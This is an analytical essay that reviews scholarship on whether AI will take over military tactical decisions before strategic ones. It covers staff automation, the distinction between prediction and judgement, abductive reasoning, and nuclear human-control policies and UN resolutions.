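The reasoning ladder has four levels and extends the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". At the first level, a strategist predicts what will happen if present trends continue. At the second, the strategist estimates the effect of a familiar action, and at the third, judges an action the organisation has never tried by analogy with other cases. At the fourth, the strategist builds a new model of how causes produce results, as Sam Walton did when he designed Walmart's network of shops around a supply problem. For the blockaded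 island, the four questions might be when the fuel will run out, whether escorted convoys would get through, whether an airlift like the one to Berlin in 1948 would work, and whether an arrangement nobody has yet imagined could make the blockade pointless.

The delegation ladder follows a human career. A machine may gather information like an analyst, propose options like an associate, make recurring decisions within fixed limits like the manager of a unit, or commit the whole firm like a chief executive. Progress up this ladder depends on four conditions:

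- whether anyone can score the machine's decisions credibly and repeatedly
- whether the organisation can contain or reverse its errors
- whether the organisation can state what a good result is
- whether someone can audit the system and take responsibility for it

These closely match four of the reasons for expecting tactical automation first: plentiful data, smaller losses, measurable goals and clear authority. Jamming, another of the reasons, has no counterpart in business, presumably because firms rarely lose contact with their branches.

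A task at any level of reasoning could in principle reach any tier of delegation, because machines earn discretion through a record of good performance, however they reason. The essay's example is algorithmic trading, where competition quickly led firms to hand decisions to machines once there was a trusted measure on which machines did better. The essay concludes that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, which may not be where the reasoning is deepest.

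If the decisions that are easiest to score are automated first, most tactical decisions would come early in war, because a hit is easier to score than a peace settlement. The forecast of the island's fuel would also come before an infantry assault. The analogy with business is limited, though, because an enemy hides its losses, so even tactical scores can be wrong. A firm can try a new price in one city and withdraw it a week later, and a trader quickly learns the result of a trade. The essay also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An air-defence system scored on interceptions, for instance, might waste its missiles on decoys.

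Strategic judgement could also become easier to measure. The essay argues that delegating higher-level decisions has to wait for benchmarks, simulations and audits that give credible evidence of good judgement without waiting years for outcomes. A test of strategic judgement that governments trusted would remove one of the main obstacles to delegating strategy.

### Why headquarters might come first

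In some ways, software can work more easily at a headquarters than at the front. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text, and staff officers spend much of their time reading reports and writing orders, estimates and briefings. A headquarters also has electricity, computers and usually good network connections, and software there doesn't need a robotic body.

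Front-line tasks can be hard to automate. The *Strategy Science* essay cites Moravec's paradox, that things people find basic can be very hard for computers, while some things people consider advanced are easier. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?* recounts how protesters in San Francisco stranded driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. An enemy would try harder than those protesters to disable military systems. War on the Rocks' *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (2024) argues that battlefield tasks require an irreducible minimum of people, and that technology often displaces people without eliminating the need for them.

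Benjamin Jensen, a US Army reserve officer who directs the Futures Lab at CSIS, makes a detailed case for automating military staffs in *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven't changed much* (Defense One, 2025). He writes that Napoleon would recognise a modern staff, although staffs have grown so large that adding people now brings little benefit. He thinks AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps by themselves, can read doctrine, draft operational plans and generate courses of action. Jensen adds that large command posts give off radio signals, which make them easy to destroy with missiles and drones, as Russian headquarters in Ukraine have shown. If smaller staffs are more likely to survive, armies that automate headquarters work gain an advantage in war.

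Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, compared three designs for an AI-assisted staff. One scenario was a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which, judging by the table above, looks like the kind of problem least suitable for a machine. In the design that did best, agents and people continually revised the plan and offered the commander several options. Jensen and Strohmeyer say AI can shorten decisions from days to minutes. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which supplies AI to the US military, so he has an interest in that conclusion. He and Jensen also expect China to attack American decision networks, in which case headquarters could not rely on good connections either.

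Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, makes a similar case for the Pentagon, where he is a civilian planner. One task reached him weeks late because officials had sent it to the wrong office several times. He expects AI to route such work consistently better than people do, and he would also automate much of the drafting and tracking. But he wants officers to frame ambiguous problems themselves before turning to AI, and people to remain responsible. He expects automation to be slower on classified networks, which are often cut off from other systems. That obstacle may be shrinking, since Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on the Pentagon's classified networks.

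In *AI, Automation, and War*, the sociologist Anthony King reaches a similar conclusion from what armed forces have done with AI over the past decade. He expects AI mainly to speed up planning, targeting and cyber operations, and he describes armed forces bringing civilian technologists into their operational headquarters to make this work. He rejects the idea that swarms and killer robots will take over the battlefield.

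A US Army exercise provides some evidence both for and against the expectation that tactical decisions will be automated first. *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models to analyse missions and draft orders during an exercise in April. The brigade could send its battalions a warning order within half an hour of hearing from division, and the battalions finished their defences 72 hours early. But its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, did not use AI to develop courses of action, because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". All of this planning was tactical, but the brigade used AI only for the parts that involved text, not for those that required reasoning about terrain. A language model might even be better at writing a memo on alliance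 politics, which is strategic work, than at planning the defence of a ridge.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, doubt that language models are ready for higher headquarters. In experiments at the US Army War College, the models were unreliable at arithmetic, geographical reasoning and long-term memory, and an agent would carry those faults through a chain of tasks. At least some of these experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has already improved. They also think that models trained on past examples cannot handle the unprecedented problems that war presents.

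Even if staff work is automated first, strategic decisions need not follow. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that under US Army doctrine the commander frames the problem and accepts the risk, while the staff prepares estimates and compares options. It places AI in the staff's role. Having AI draft an order does not delegate the decision if the commander can judge the draft. But summaries also shape decisions. In Bell's exercise, AI processed more than 25,000 reports in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds. No commander could have checked the resulting picture against all of them. If headquarters decisions are automated first, it will probably be because AI took over the judgements involved in summarising reports without anyone formally delegating them.

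### What general models change

Bounded tasks were especially important in 2018 because each AI program could do only one thing. A general language model can discuss fuel stocks, maritime law and an admiral's likely motives in the same conversation. Payne's view has changed too. By 2024 he was writing about AI that could deduce human intentions and might transform strategy, and in 2026 he reported that models playing national leaders reasoned about what their opponents believed. His earlier objection, that AI made no attempt to understand other minds, is no longer a reason to treat tactics and strategy differently.

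General models also weaken the arguments about goals and data, but do not remove them. A model can accept a goal in ordinary words and learn about blockades from histories and memoirs instead of from thousands of trials. But the shortage of trials affects testing as well as training. A persuasive plan for ending a blockade may still be bad, and a government has nowhere near 430 blockades to test such plans on.

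The other reasons don't depend on AI being narrow. With more general models, missiles would still arrive just as quickly, an unnecessary war would be just as harmful, and the question of who had the authority to start it would remain. Jamming may matter even more than before, because the most capable models run in data centres. A unit that has lost its connection may have to rely on smaller, specialised software while headquarters uses a general model.

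The remaining reasons still support the claim that tactical decisions will be automated first, but they mostly concern machines that act without approval. They apply much less to a headquarters that gradually loses the ability to check its machines' advice, because advice seldom has to arrive within seconds and the leader who signs it keeps the legal authority.

Strategic decisions might also become faster. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to one another's moves in strategic scenarios. He calls the results anecdotal, but they suggested a future in which AI agents trade dozens of moves a day. If there were 48 moves a day, a cabinet that wanted to approve each one would have to meet every half hour, day and night. Mazarr doubts, however, that leaders will ever hand strategy over completely.

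## The case that strategic command depends on human judgement

Most of the reasons for expecting machines to take over tactical decisions first could weaken with time. Some scholars make the stronger claim that command in war requires something AI does not supply, but they disagree about what that is. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, then both at the University of Toronto, argue that it is deciding what each possible outcome is worth. James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen points to the way commanders make sense of a situation, and Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen of the University of Leicester point to a form of reasoning. A good reply to one of these arguments may not answer the others.

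### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information about the present or the future, so software that labels a shape in a photograph as a missile launcher is predicting. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible result would be. In war, this includes setting a campaign's aims and its limits, such as the rules of engagement. Machine learning has made prediction faster and cheaper, but Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machines do not understand why any of their predictions matter.

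Goldfarb and Lindsay compare prediction and judgement to bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and therefore want more butter. Suppose a headquarters has enough photo analysts to assess 20 suspicious buildings a day, and software then lets it assess 2,000. Somebody now has to decide for many more buildings how sure to be before attacking, and how much harm to civilians the destruction of a weapons store would justify. Goldfarb and Lindsay see the same pattern in earlier technology. Guided weapons let smaller forces hit targets precisely, but armies then needed larger headquarters and better-educated people to direct them.

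If a commander can state precisely what to do in which circumstances, that judgement needs to be made only once, and a machine can then apply it to any number of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI's usefulness to depend on how clear the judgement is and how good the data are.

| | Plentiful, reliable data | Sparse or unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines do best (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (a weapon may attack the wrong target) |
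| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People do best (strategy and command) |

Decisions about sending spare parts for aircraft belong in the top left of the table. Suppose, with invented figures, that sending a base a part it doesn't need creates a loss of 1 unit, while failing to send a part it does need grounds an aircraft and creates a loss of 9. If *p* is the probability that the base will need the part, the average loss is 9*p* from holding it back and 1 − *p* from sending it, so sending is better whenever *p* is above 10%. Software can estimate *p* from years of maintenance records, and a logistics officer can assign values to the two losses in an afternoon. The software can then decide thousands of shipments a day without human approval, although the officer would have to revise those values if transport aircraft became scarce.

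One decision in the bottom right is whether a government should bomb a port in a third country through which its enemy receives supplies. Bombing is worthwhile only if the probability of the third country joining the war is below the gain from closing the port divided by the loss if that country joins. One minister thinks the loss would be twice the gain, and so accepts a risk of up to 50%. Another thinks it would be five times the gain and accepts no more than 20%. If an AI put the risk at 5% or 70%, the ministers would agree on what to do. At 30%, the decision depends entirely on whose valuation the government adopts, and a better forecast would not help. The forecast would also be doubtful, because few comparable cases exist.

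The table only partly matches the levels of command. Goldfarb and Lindsay think machines are suited to theatre-wide logistics, which is operational work, but they think automating target selection, a tactical task, is dangerous where the data are poor. Their model is therefore a better argument for keeping people in charge of strategy than for expecting tactics to be automated first.

Goldfarb and Lindsay even expect junior soldiers to need more judgement than before. The American general Charles Krulak coined the term "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose actions can have large political consequences. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that with AI, such a corporal would have to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, and perhaps reprogram the system when something unforeseen happens. The enemy also has a reason to make judgement harder. It might park its launchers beside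 hospitals if software has become good at finding them, so that the other side, having found them, has to judge whether it may attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay think wars fought with AI could therefore drag on without a clear result, contrary to the common prediction that they will be very fast.

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that good data, like judgement, becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, and stress that war may provide neither good data nor clear judgement. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) links institutions to the conditions that make AI viable.

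### Stating or copying a leader's judgement

One reply is that leaders could state their judgement in advance. A cabinet might tell its software that a wider war would do five times as much harm as closing the port would do good. The software would then bomb the port whenever it forecast a less than 20% chance of a wider war. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that stating judgement in advance would permit automation, and add that it would encourage an organisation to concentrate decisions at the top, since one commander's choice could apply to every machine.

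But the cabinet might want to change the factor of five if an ally threatened to leave the war, or if supplies from the port were keeping a besieged city alive. Goldfarb and Lindsay make a similar point about medicine. For some illnesses the diagnosis determines the treatment, so a developer can build the treatment into the software. Patients with diabetes or depression differ too much for that, so a doctor has to judge each case. Strategic decisions are more like treating depression, because the details that matter are hard to list beforehand.

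Alternatively, a machine might learn what leaders want from their past choices. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* reviews the 2018 book in which Goldfarb and two co-authors introduced the distinction between prediction and judgement. The review gives the example of predicting what a human driver would do if a truck pulled out in front. Software can do this by finding similar situations in recorded driving, so judgement becomes another thing to predict. Similarly, a model might use a prime minister's speeches, minutes and past decisions to predict whether the prime minister would bomb the port.

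But each past choice reveals little. Suppose the prime minister once refused to bomb a similar port when the risk of a wider war was 30%. This shows only that the prime minister thought a wider war more than 3.3 times as bad as closing the port would be good. The true figure could be 4 or 40. If the prime minister privately believed the risk was 60%, it could be as low as 1.7. Tesla can record enormous numbers of its customers' choices, but a prime minister makes perhaps a handful of such decisions in a career. The reviewer also warns against applying data from Tesla drivers to soldiers driving tanks. And even a perfect copy of one prime minister's judgement would be no use to voters who had just elected another to change course.

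These replies do not show that machines can take over strategic judgement, but they weaken the argument as a forecast. Greater demand for judgement also gives armed forces a reason to look for ways to meet it with fewer people. A staff with 2,000 buildings to judge each day might well adopt a ready-made rule instead of finding a hundred times as many people. Goldfarb and Lindsay give good grounds for thinking that someone must decide what outcomes are worth, but that could be whoever wrote the rule rather than a minister deciding afresh each time.

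Their 2020 essay also concerns machine learning as a tool for prediction, which they distinguish from artificial general intelligence. If asked about the port, a current language model will readily generate values for *G* and *L* and arguments for them, though the values may be poor. Even if the values were wise, many people would object that an AI has no right to choose them. That objection is about authority, so it would apply however capable the AI became.

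### Orientation

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, builds on orientation, the second step in Boyd's OODA loop. In his last presentation, in 1995, Boyd drew a more complicated loop than the popular simple circle, with orientation influencing all the other steps. He described orientation as a view of the world "shaped by genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, and unfolding circumstances". So when two officers watch the same tanks halt at a border, one who remembers how the last war began may see an invasion while the other sees an exercise.

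Johnson thinks strategic command is work for humans. Developers train algorithms on fixed sets of data, which leave out much of the political and cultural setting of a war, and the enemy reacts to each move in ways the data may not cover. He accepts that human intuition is often biased, but he thinks people can draw on experience to make quick, workable decisions in new situations. He also thinks machines handle some questions badly, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should sue for peace instead of escalating.

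Goldfarb and Lindsay interpret the loop differently from Johnson. They match orientation with prediction, which AI is now taking over, and think people contribute mainly at the next step, deciding. Johnson reserves orientation for people, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do much of it. Because of this disagreement, the two arguments cannot simply be combined, even though they reach similar conclusions.

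Orientation in Boyd's sense is also so broad that any machine will lack part of it, such as a genetic heritage. This matters for command only if the missing parts make the machine's decisions worse, which Johnson gives reasons to expect but does not measure. Language models have also learned from a great deal of what people have written about their own cultures and wars, unlike the specialised systems Johnson had in mind. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, also draws on Boyd, but asks how well people and AI work together under uncertainty rather than how reliable the AI is by itself. If Pfaff's approach is right, people and AI may carry out orientation together, as a team.

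Johnson limits his argument to "narrow" AI. He concedes that artificial general intelligence, if anyone built it, could complete the whole loop without human intervention and outwit any human opponent. His objection therefore gets weaker as systems become more general.

### Why tactical limits may not protect strategy

Johnson also argues that armed forces cannot contain the strategic effects of AI by limiting it to tactical decisions, partly because tactical mistakes can have strategic consequences. He notes that in 2003 the automated system of an American Patriot air-defence missile misidentified a friendly US F-18, the operators failed to correct the error, and the pilot died. If the aircraft had belonged to a neutral country, the same error could have brought that country into the war.

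Another reason is that people base their decisions on what software shows them. Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people's "cognitive intake" if it selects their information without disclosing what it left out. If software shows a general 12 of 400 reports, the general's decision may depend mostly on how the software chose those 12.

Johnson takes another reason from Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Perrow called a system tightly coupled if a fault in one part quickly affects the others, and he thought such systems needed central control to respond fast. Complex systems, whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees, generally need the people closest to the problem to respond. These needs conflict in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, and Johnson fears that AI will make military command such a system. Senior officers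 with live data from the front would be tempted to run small actions themselves, while junior officers under pressure to act quickly might alter their software in ways that defeated their government's aims.

Johnson concludes that AI makes human involvement more important throughout the chain of command. But his argument also supports the view that delegation to AI will spread upward. If the effects of tactical AI reach the strategic level, reserving strategy for people and giving tactics to machines will not keep strategy fully under human control. Scharre's fear that leaders might be unable to limit or stop a war fought by machines depends on much the same process. Johnson also expects the boundary between machine prediction and human judgement to blur, partly because states want to gain an advantage by moving first.

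The support is only partial, because affecting a strategic decision is different from making it. If an attack drone destroys a bus full of a third country's citizens, the cabinet has to deal with a crisis that a machine caused, but it can still choose between an apology, compensation and a wider war. The decision passes to machines only if the cabinet relies on analysis it cannot assess, or if automatic responses have already determined the outcome.

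Armed forces could also remove human judgement even if they need it. Johnson shows, at most, that wars will go badly without human judgement at every level, and he warns that AI may push aside the "genius" of human commanders just when it is most needed.

### Induction and abduction

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the most sweeping of these arguments in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that command decisions need abduction, but machine learning relies on induction, and neither form of reasoning can replace the other.

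Induction generalises from cases. If enemy guns have shelled a village on each of the past 60 nights, they will probably shell it tonight. Suppose that on the 61st night the guns are silent. Abduction looks for the best explanation of this surprise. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) sets out the three steps that the philosopher Charles Peirce gave it:

1. Somebody observes a surprising fact. (The guns have stopped.)
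2. If a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would follow. (If the enemy were moving its guns north for an offensive, they would stop firing here.)
3. There is therefore a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

Other hypotheses would also explain the silence. The enemy may have run out of shells, or may want the defenders to relax. A commander who has just heard about heavy traffic on the road north might judge an offensive more likely and move the reserves. That could be a mistake, because abduction gives a reason for suspicion, not proof. Sixty more nights of shelling records would not help, because none of them contains the silence that needs explaining. *Awareness* describes abduction as starting from a few significant facts, as doctors do when they diagnose, rather than from a mass of data ready for statistical analysis. This is why Hunter and Bowen say more data or computing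 power cannot solve the problem.

Hunter and Bowen apply this to tactical as well as strategic command, since a platoon leader who finds a village unexpectedly empty also has to explain a surprise. If they are right, the usual reasons for trusting machines with tactics are much weaker than they look, and the tactical-first claim could be true only because armed forces were making a mistake.

Hunter and Bowen draw on Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Some computer scientists hoped to program abduction with Bayesian networks, which calculate how probable different causes are. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, based on an interview with Larson, reports that he regards these as variants of induction and calls them "abduction in name only". Systems that learn from examples have failed in ways that fit the argument. A 2023 essay in Military Strategy Magazine recounts how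 US marines approached a system designed to detect human movement. It did not detect them when they did somersaults or hid under cardboard boxes, whereas a human sentry who saw a box moving closer would have looked for an explanation.

Hunter and Bowen think the biggest hurdle is undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly. They cite a proof that the rules of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* allow players to build a computer inside the game, so no program can work out the winner from every position. War is presumably no simpler. But people can't always work out the winner either, and they still play Magic well. A state at war needs better decisions than its enemy's, and a machine could make those without being right in every case.

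The broader problem with the argument is that the way a system learns does not determine how it can reason afterwards. A child learns to talk from examples and can later use language to work out who took the biscuits. A fixed limit has also been harder to defend since 2026, when AI models proved mathematical results that people had tried and failed to prove for years. Each step of a proof is deduction, in which the conclusion has to follow. But finding such a proof presumably requires guessing what might make the result true and then trying it, which looks a good deal like abduction. Hunter and Bowen wrote in an endnote that general AI exists only in science fiction, a common view in 2023 that is much harder to rely on now.

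However, success in mathematics does not show that AI understands political purpose. Mathematicians posed the problems, so the AI did not have to decide what was worth proving, and other people could check each step of its answer. But no program can check a guess that the guns have gone north, and the enemy may have arranged the traffic to encourage that guess. Experiments, including simulated crises, are needed to test how well AI chooses between explanations when someone is trying to deceive it, because the definition of induction cannot settle that question.

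Some philosophers would still see a permanent limit to AI. The essay in Military Strategy Magazine describes the view of J. Mark Bishop, who builds on John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle held that manipulating symbols by rules can never amount to understanding what they mean. Bishop concludes that AI will keep improving at particular tasks but will always be prone to stupid mistakes. The essay takes no side on whether he is right. Even if Searle's argument is correct, a system that understood nothing might still give better advice than a general. This lack of understanding would matter to a government only if it led to worse results or if the government thought that war decisions required someone who understood them.

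### Clausewitz in late 2026

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, influenced all of these authors. Goldfarb and Lindsay open their essay with his warning that a commander's talent works outside any model of war. Two articles from late 2026 also use his ideas but reach different conclusions.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, concentrate on *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for the ability to recognise quickly, amid confusion, a truth that most people would miss or find only after long reflection. Commanders partly inherit this ability and partly develop it through education and experience. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry that relying on AI will stop officers from developing it.

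*Coup d'œil* is not clearly a reason to keep humans in command, though. It involves quickly recognising a pattern that ordinary people miss, which is one of the things machine learning does best, at least where it has plenty of examples. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat can accept this, because they say the main challenge is not whether machines can sometimes recommend better operations.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's other argument from Clausewitz is stronger. Clausewitz called war an act of policy, only a means to a political goal. They argue that AI systems can contain political and ethical choices that commanders cannot see, which breaks the chain of accountability between the use of force and the policy it serves. For instance, a developer might set the amount of expected civilian harm at which a system stops recommending a target. A commander who sees only the remaining targets accepts that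 choice without knowing it was made. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the developer, rather than the person who answers for the war, has stated the judgement in advance. This objection would hold even if AI were good at strategy.

M. L. R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, is less certain that judgement has to stay human. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 3 December 2026), he defines strategy as calculating how means relate to political ends when opponents interact and much is uncertain. He argues that AI is making intelligence abundant, including the ability to compare evidence and generate plans, and that this makes judgement more important. This resembles Goldfarb and Lindsay's main argument. But Smith says his definition does not presume that strategic reasoning must be human, and he leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise strategic judgement.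 He is more concerned with the capabilities of such systems than with their nature.

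## The case that governments can keep the highest decisions

Leaders could keep strategic decisions for themselves even if AI came to plan wars better than any cabinet. Democracies already let elected politicians overrule generals who know far more about war, because voters care who decides as well as how good the decision is. People who hold this view expect leaders to delegate lower-level decisions to AI but keep the highest ones.

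### Leaders who reach down

Leaders have their own reasons to keep power over war. A president who let software decide whether to fight would have less to offer in negotiations and would still take the blame for a defeat. Letting machines act without approval makes a drone unit faster, but it benefits a president much less.

Better communications have often let leaders make more of the decisions. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) compares two invasions. The German 7th Panzer Division made its own decisions as it crossed France in 1940, when higher headquarters had no means of controlling it in detail. In 2003, the whole chain of command above the US 1st Marine Division watched from afar as it advanced into Iraq, and the division's commander could make his own decisions only because his superiors chose to let him. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander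 often had to approve targets even for squad or platoon operations.

Simonetti and Tripodi expect machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while decisions move further towards the top. Commanders would act less like coaches and more like chess players moving pieces. The operational headquarters might disappear, because the strategic commander would see the same picture as the squad. Payne expected the opposite in 2015, when he wrote that machines at the front would act too fast for senior officers to follow. Both could be right if leaders set limits in advance and machines fight within them.

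These historical cases show that leaders take control from other people when a network allows it. They are only partial evidence about AI, because leaders may act differently when the alternative is a machine that decides faster and perhaps better than they can.

Approving tactical decisions from above also takes time. A commander who spent 20 minutes on each of 300 strikes in a week would have to review about 43 a day, which would take more than 14 hours. The commander could instead approve strikes in batches, leave some to subordinates, or have software reduce each case to a summary that takes a minute to read. With the summaries, the commander would still approve every strike, but the software would do most of the assessment.

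Simonetti and Tripodi see a similar danger for political leaders, who might treat AI as an all-seeing "oracle" and stop consulting experienced staff. A leader who did this would hold more formal power than before, but fewer people would question the AI's advice. Simonetti and Tripodi also fear that leaders who think they can fight without risking their own troops will find preventive war more attractive.

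### What automation needs from an organisation

Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* suggests another reason governments may have a choice. He argues that a machine can replace a person only if institutions supply good data and settled judgements about what to do. A ride-sharing company can automate routes and billing because maps follow common standards and the company has records of earlier trips. People build and maintain such conditions, and in war the enemy has strong reasons to wreck them.

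Lindsay therefore expects militaries to automate work that is already bureaucratic. Logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis have routines and civilian counterparts, so they suit machines better than most combat does. Machines are poorly suited to strategy because governments, allies and factions disagree about its aims and change them during a war.

His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American project of the 1980s to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. The designers could not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and they could not test the system realistically before a war. Other military software became reliable because programmers fixed it while it was in use, but Parnas expected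 this war to last 30 to 90 minutes, which left no time for repairs.

If Lindsay is right, handing strategy to machines would take years of deliberate work. Officials would have to collect data, agree on goals and write down who may do what, and a government can decline to do any of this. He also thinks automated fighting would give leaders more political decisions to make. Each side in a war learns how much the other will suffer for its aims, but it would learn little about this if robots did the fighting. An enemy might attack civilians or spread the war elsewhere to find out, and leaders would then have to decide how to respond.

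The systems Lindsay described in 2023 need more preparation than general language models do. A language model can read a badly organised archive and accept a vague goal, so an official can ask it for strategic advice today without first reforming the ministry. The advice may be poor, but officials can follow it even without suitable institutions.

By his argument, the procedure for launching nuclear weapons should be fairly easy to automate, because it is one of the most scripted things an armed force does, with codes, checklists and a clear line of authority. Judging whether an attack is real would be harder to automate. The Soviet Union went some way towards automating retaliation. Institutional obstacles therefore protect vague and disputed decisions from automation better than they protect the decision to launch nuclear weapons. That decision is the most dangerous one, so it needs an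 explicit rule to protect it.

### Human-led teams for strategy

In an article for the Modern War Institute, William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College distinguish between "centaurs", teams in which a human leads and a machine helps, and "minotaurs", in which the machine leads and people carry out its instructions, as workers do in Amazon's warehouses. Barry and his colleagues think minotaurs may be appropriate at the tactical and operational levels, where speed brings an advantage, but they want centaurs at the strategic level. They reject the idea of an AI general because war raises moral questions that data cannot fully measure.

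In a strategic centaur, the machine would forecast, look for patterns and advise, including on whether to start a conflict. Senior leaders would train with it beforehand until they could tell when it had detected something people had missed. They would then weigh its advice against the purpose of the war and how they wanted it to end.

When a chess player has only 30 to 60 seconds to make a move, the human half of a centaur adds nothing. This is a reason to accept minotaurs in fast engagements. But chess doesn't show that people add much when they have plenty of time, because engines are now so strong that a human partner contributes little even in slow games. The better argument for a human strategist is that a cabinet may disagree throughout a war about what counts as winning, whereas chess players agree on it from the start.

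The proposed boundary may also be hard to maintain. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox write that AI-assisted speed can make the actions of a squad or a brigade strategic, so a machine-led team at a lower level could still make choices with strategic effects. They also warn that a side that falls behind in AI-assisted decisions may never catch up. Fear of falling behind would also push strategic teams towards letting the machine lead. They propose changing how armed forces plan and how they educate senior officers, so that leaders recognise and resist this drift. That remedy relies on leaders showing restraint when they most fear falling behind.

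### Rules that draw a line

Governments have also put limits in writing, mostly for nuclear weapons. Even officers who favour AI elsewhere tend to make an exception there. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2019, said there was no stronger supporter of military AI than he was, but called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision", according to Common Dreams.

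The US defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. This wording protects the step after the president has decided. The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the decision as well as executing it. But the next administration can replace a posture review.

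On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is not a treaty and set up no way to check compliance. It also does not rule out a machine that advises a president to launch.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) covers more of the nuclear command system. It demands "human control and oversight" over command, control and communications, including the parts that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to declare that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This oversight could extend to software that assesses warnings, but the resolution does not specify what a human overseer must be able to do. It is also not legally binding on states.

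Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained.

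A state could vote against the resolution and still oppose automated launch. The United States had already agreed to human control in its statement with China. France and Britain have a long-standing policy of "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Unusually, that policy covers the information a leader receives as well as the order to launch. But it requires only that people be involved in producing the information, and they could be involved without being able to assess it.

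The nuclear states seem more willing to state such a policy themselves than to accept one from others. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024 (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The American delegation said the new text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. On 4 December 2026, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on those states to ensure human control (WSB Radio, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

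The Pentagon's rule for weapons at the front, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and limits how machines act, mainly at the tactical level. A presidential memorandum ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, so a president can have it changed without a vote in Congress.

International talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without binding rules. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that participants agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. But the talks require consensus, so any state can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of weakening the text. Scharre had earlier told the Carnegie Council that it was an open question whether countries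 would ever agree on how to govern the technology.

Companies that supply AI can set limits too. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and reached an agreement with OpenAI, a competitor. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the designation while the case continued. Neither of the disputed limits concerned strategic advice to leaders, and the episode suggests that suppliers' terms do little to constrain a government that can punish one company and buy from another.

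| Rule | Status | Level | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version; update ordered in June 2026 | Mainly tactical | Weapons that act with a human on or out of the loop |
| US law on nuclear weapons | Statement of policy since December 2024 | Strategic | Machines carrying out a launch without human action |
| US-China statement | Political commitment from November 2024 | Strategic | Machines deciding to launch |
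| French and British policy | National policy | Strategic | Machines deciding or launching, and information produced without people |
| Resolution 80/23 | Adopted in December 2025; not binding | Strategic | Machines deciding to launch, and nuclear command systems without oversight |
| Geneva talks | No binding rules; talks continue until 2028 | Mainly tactical | Nothing yet |
| Anthropic's terms | In dispute from early 2026 | Mainly tactical | Fully autonomous weapons |

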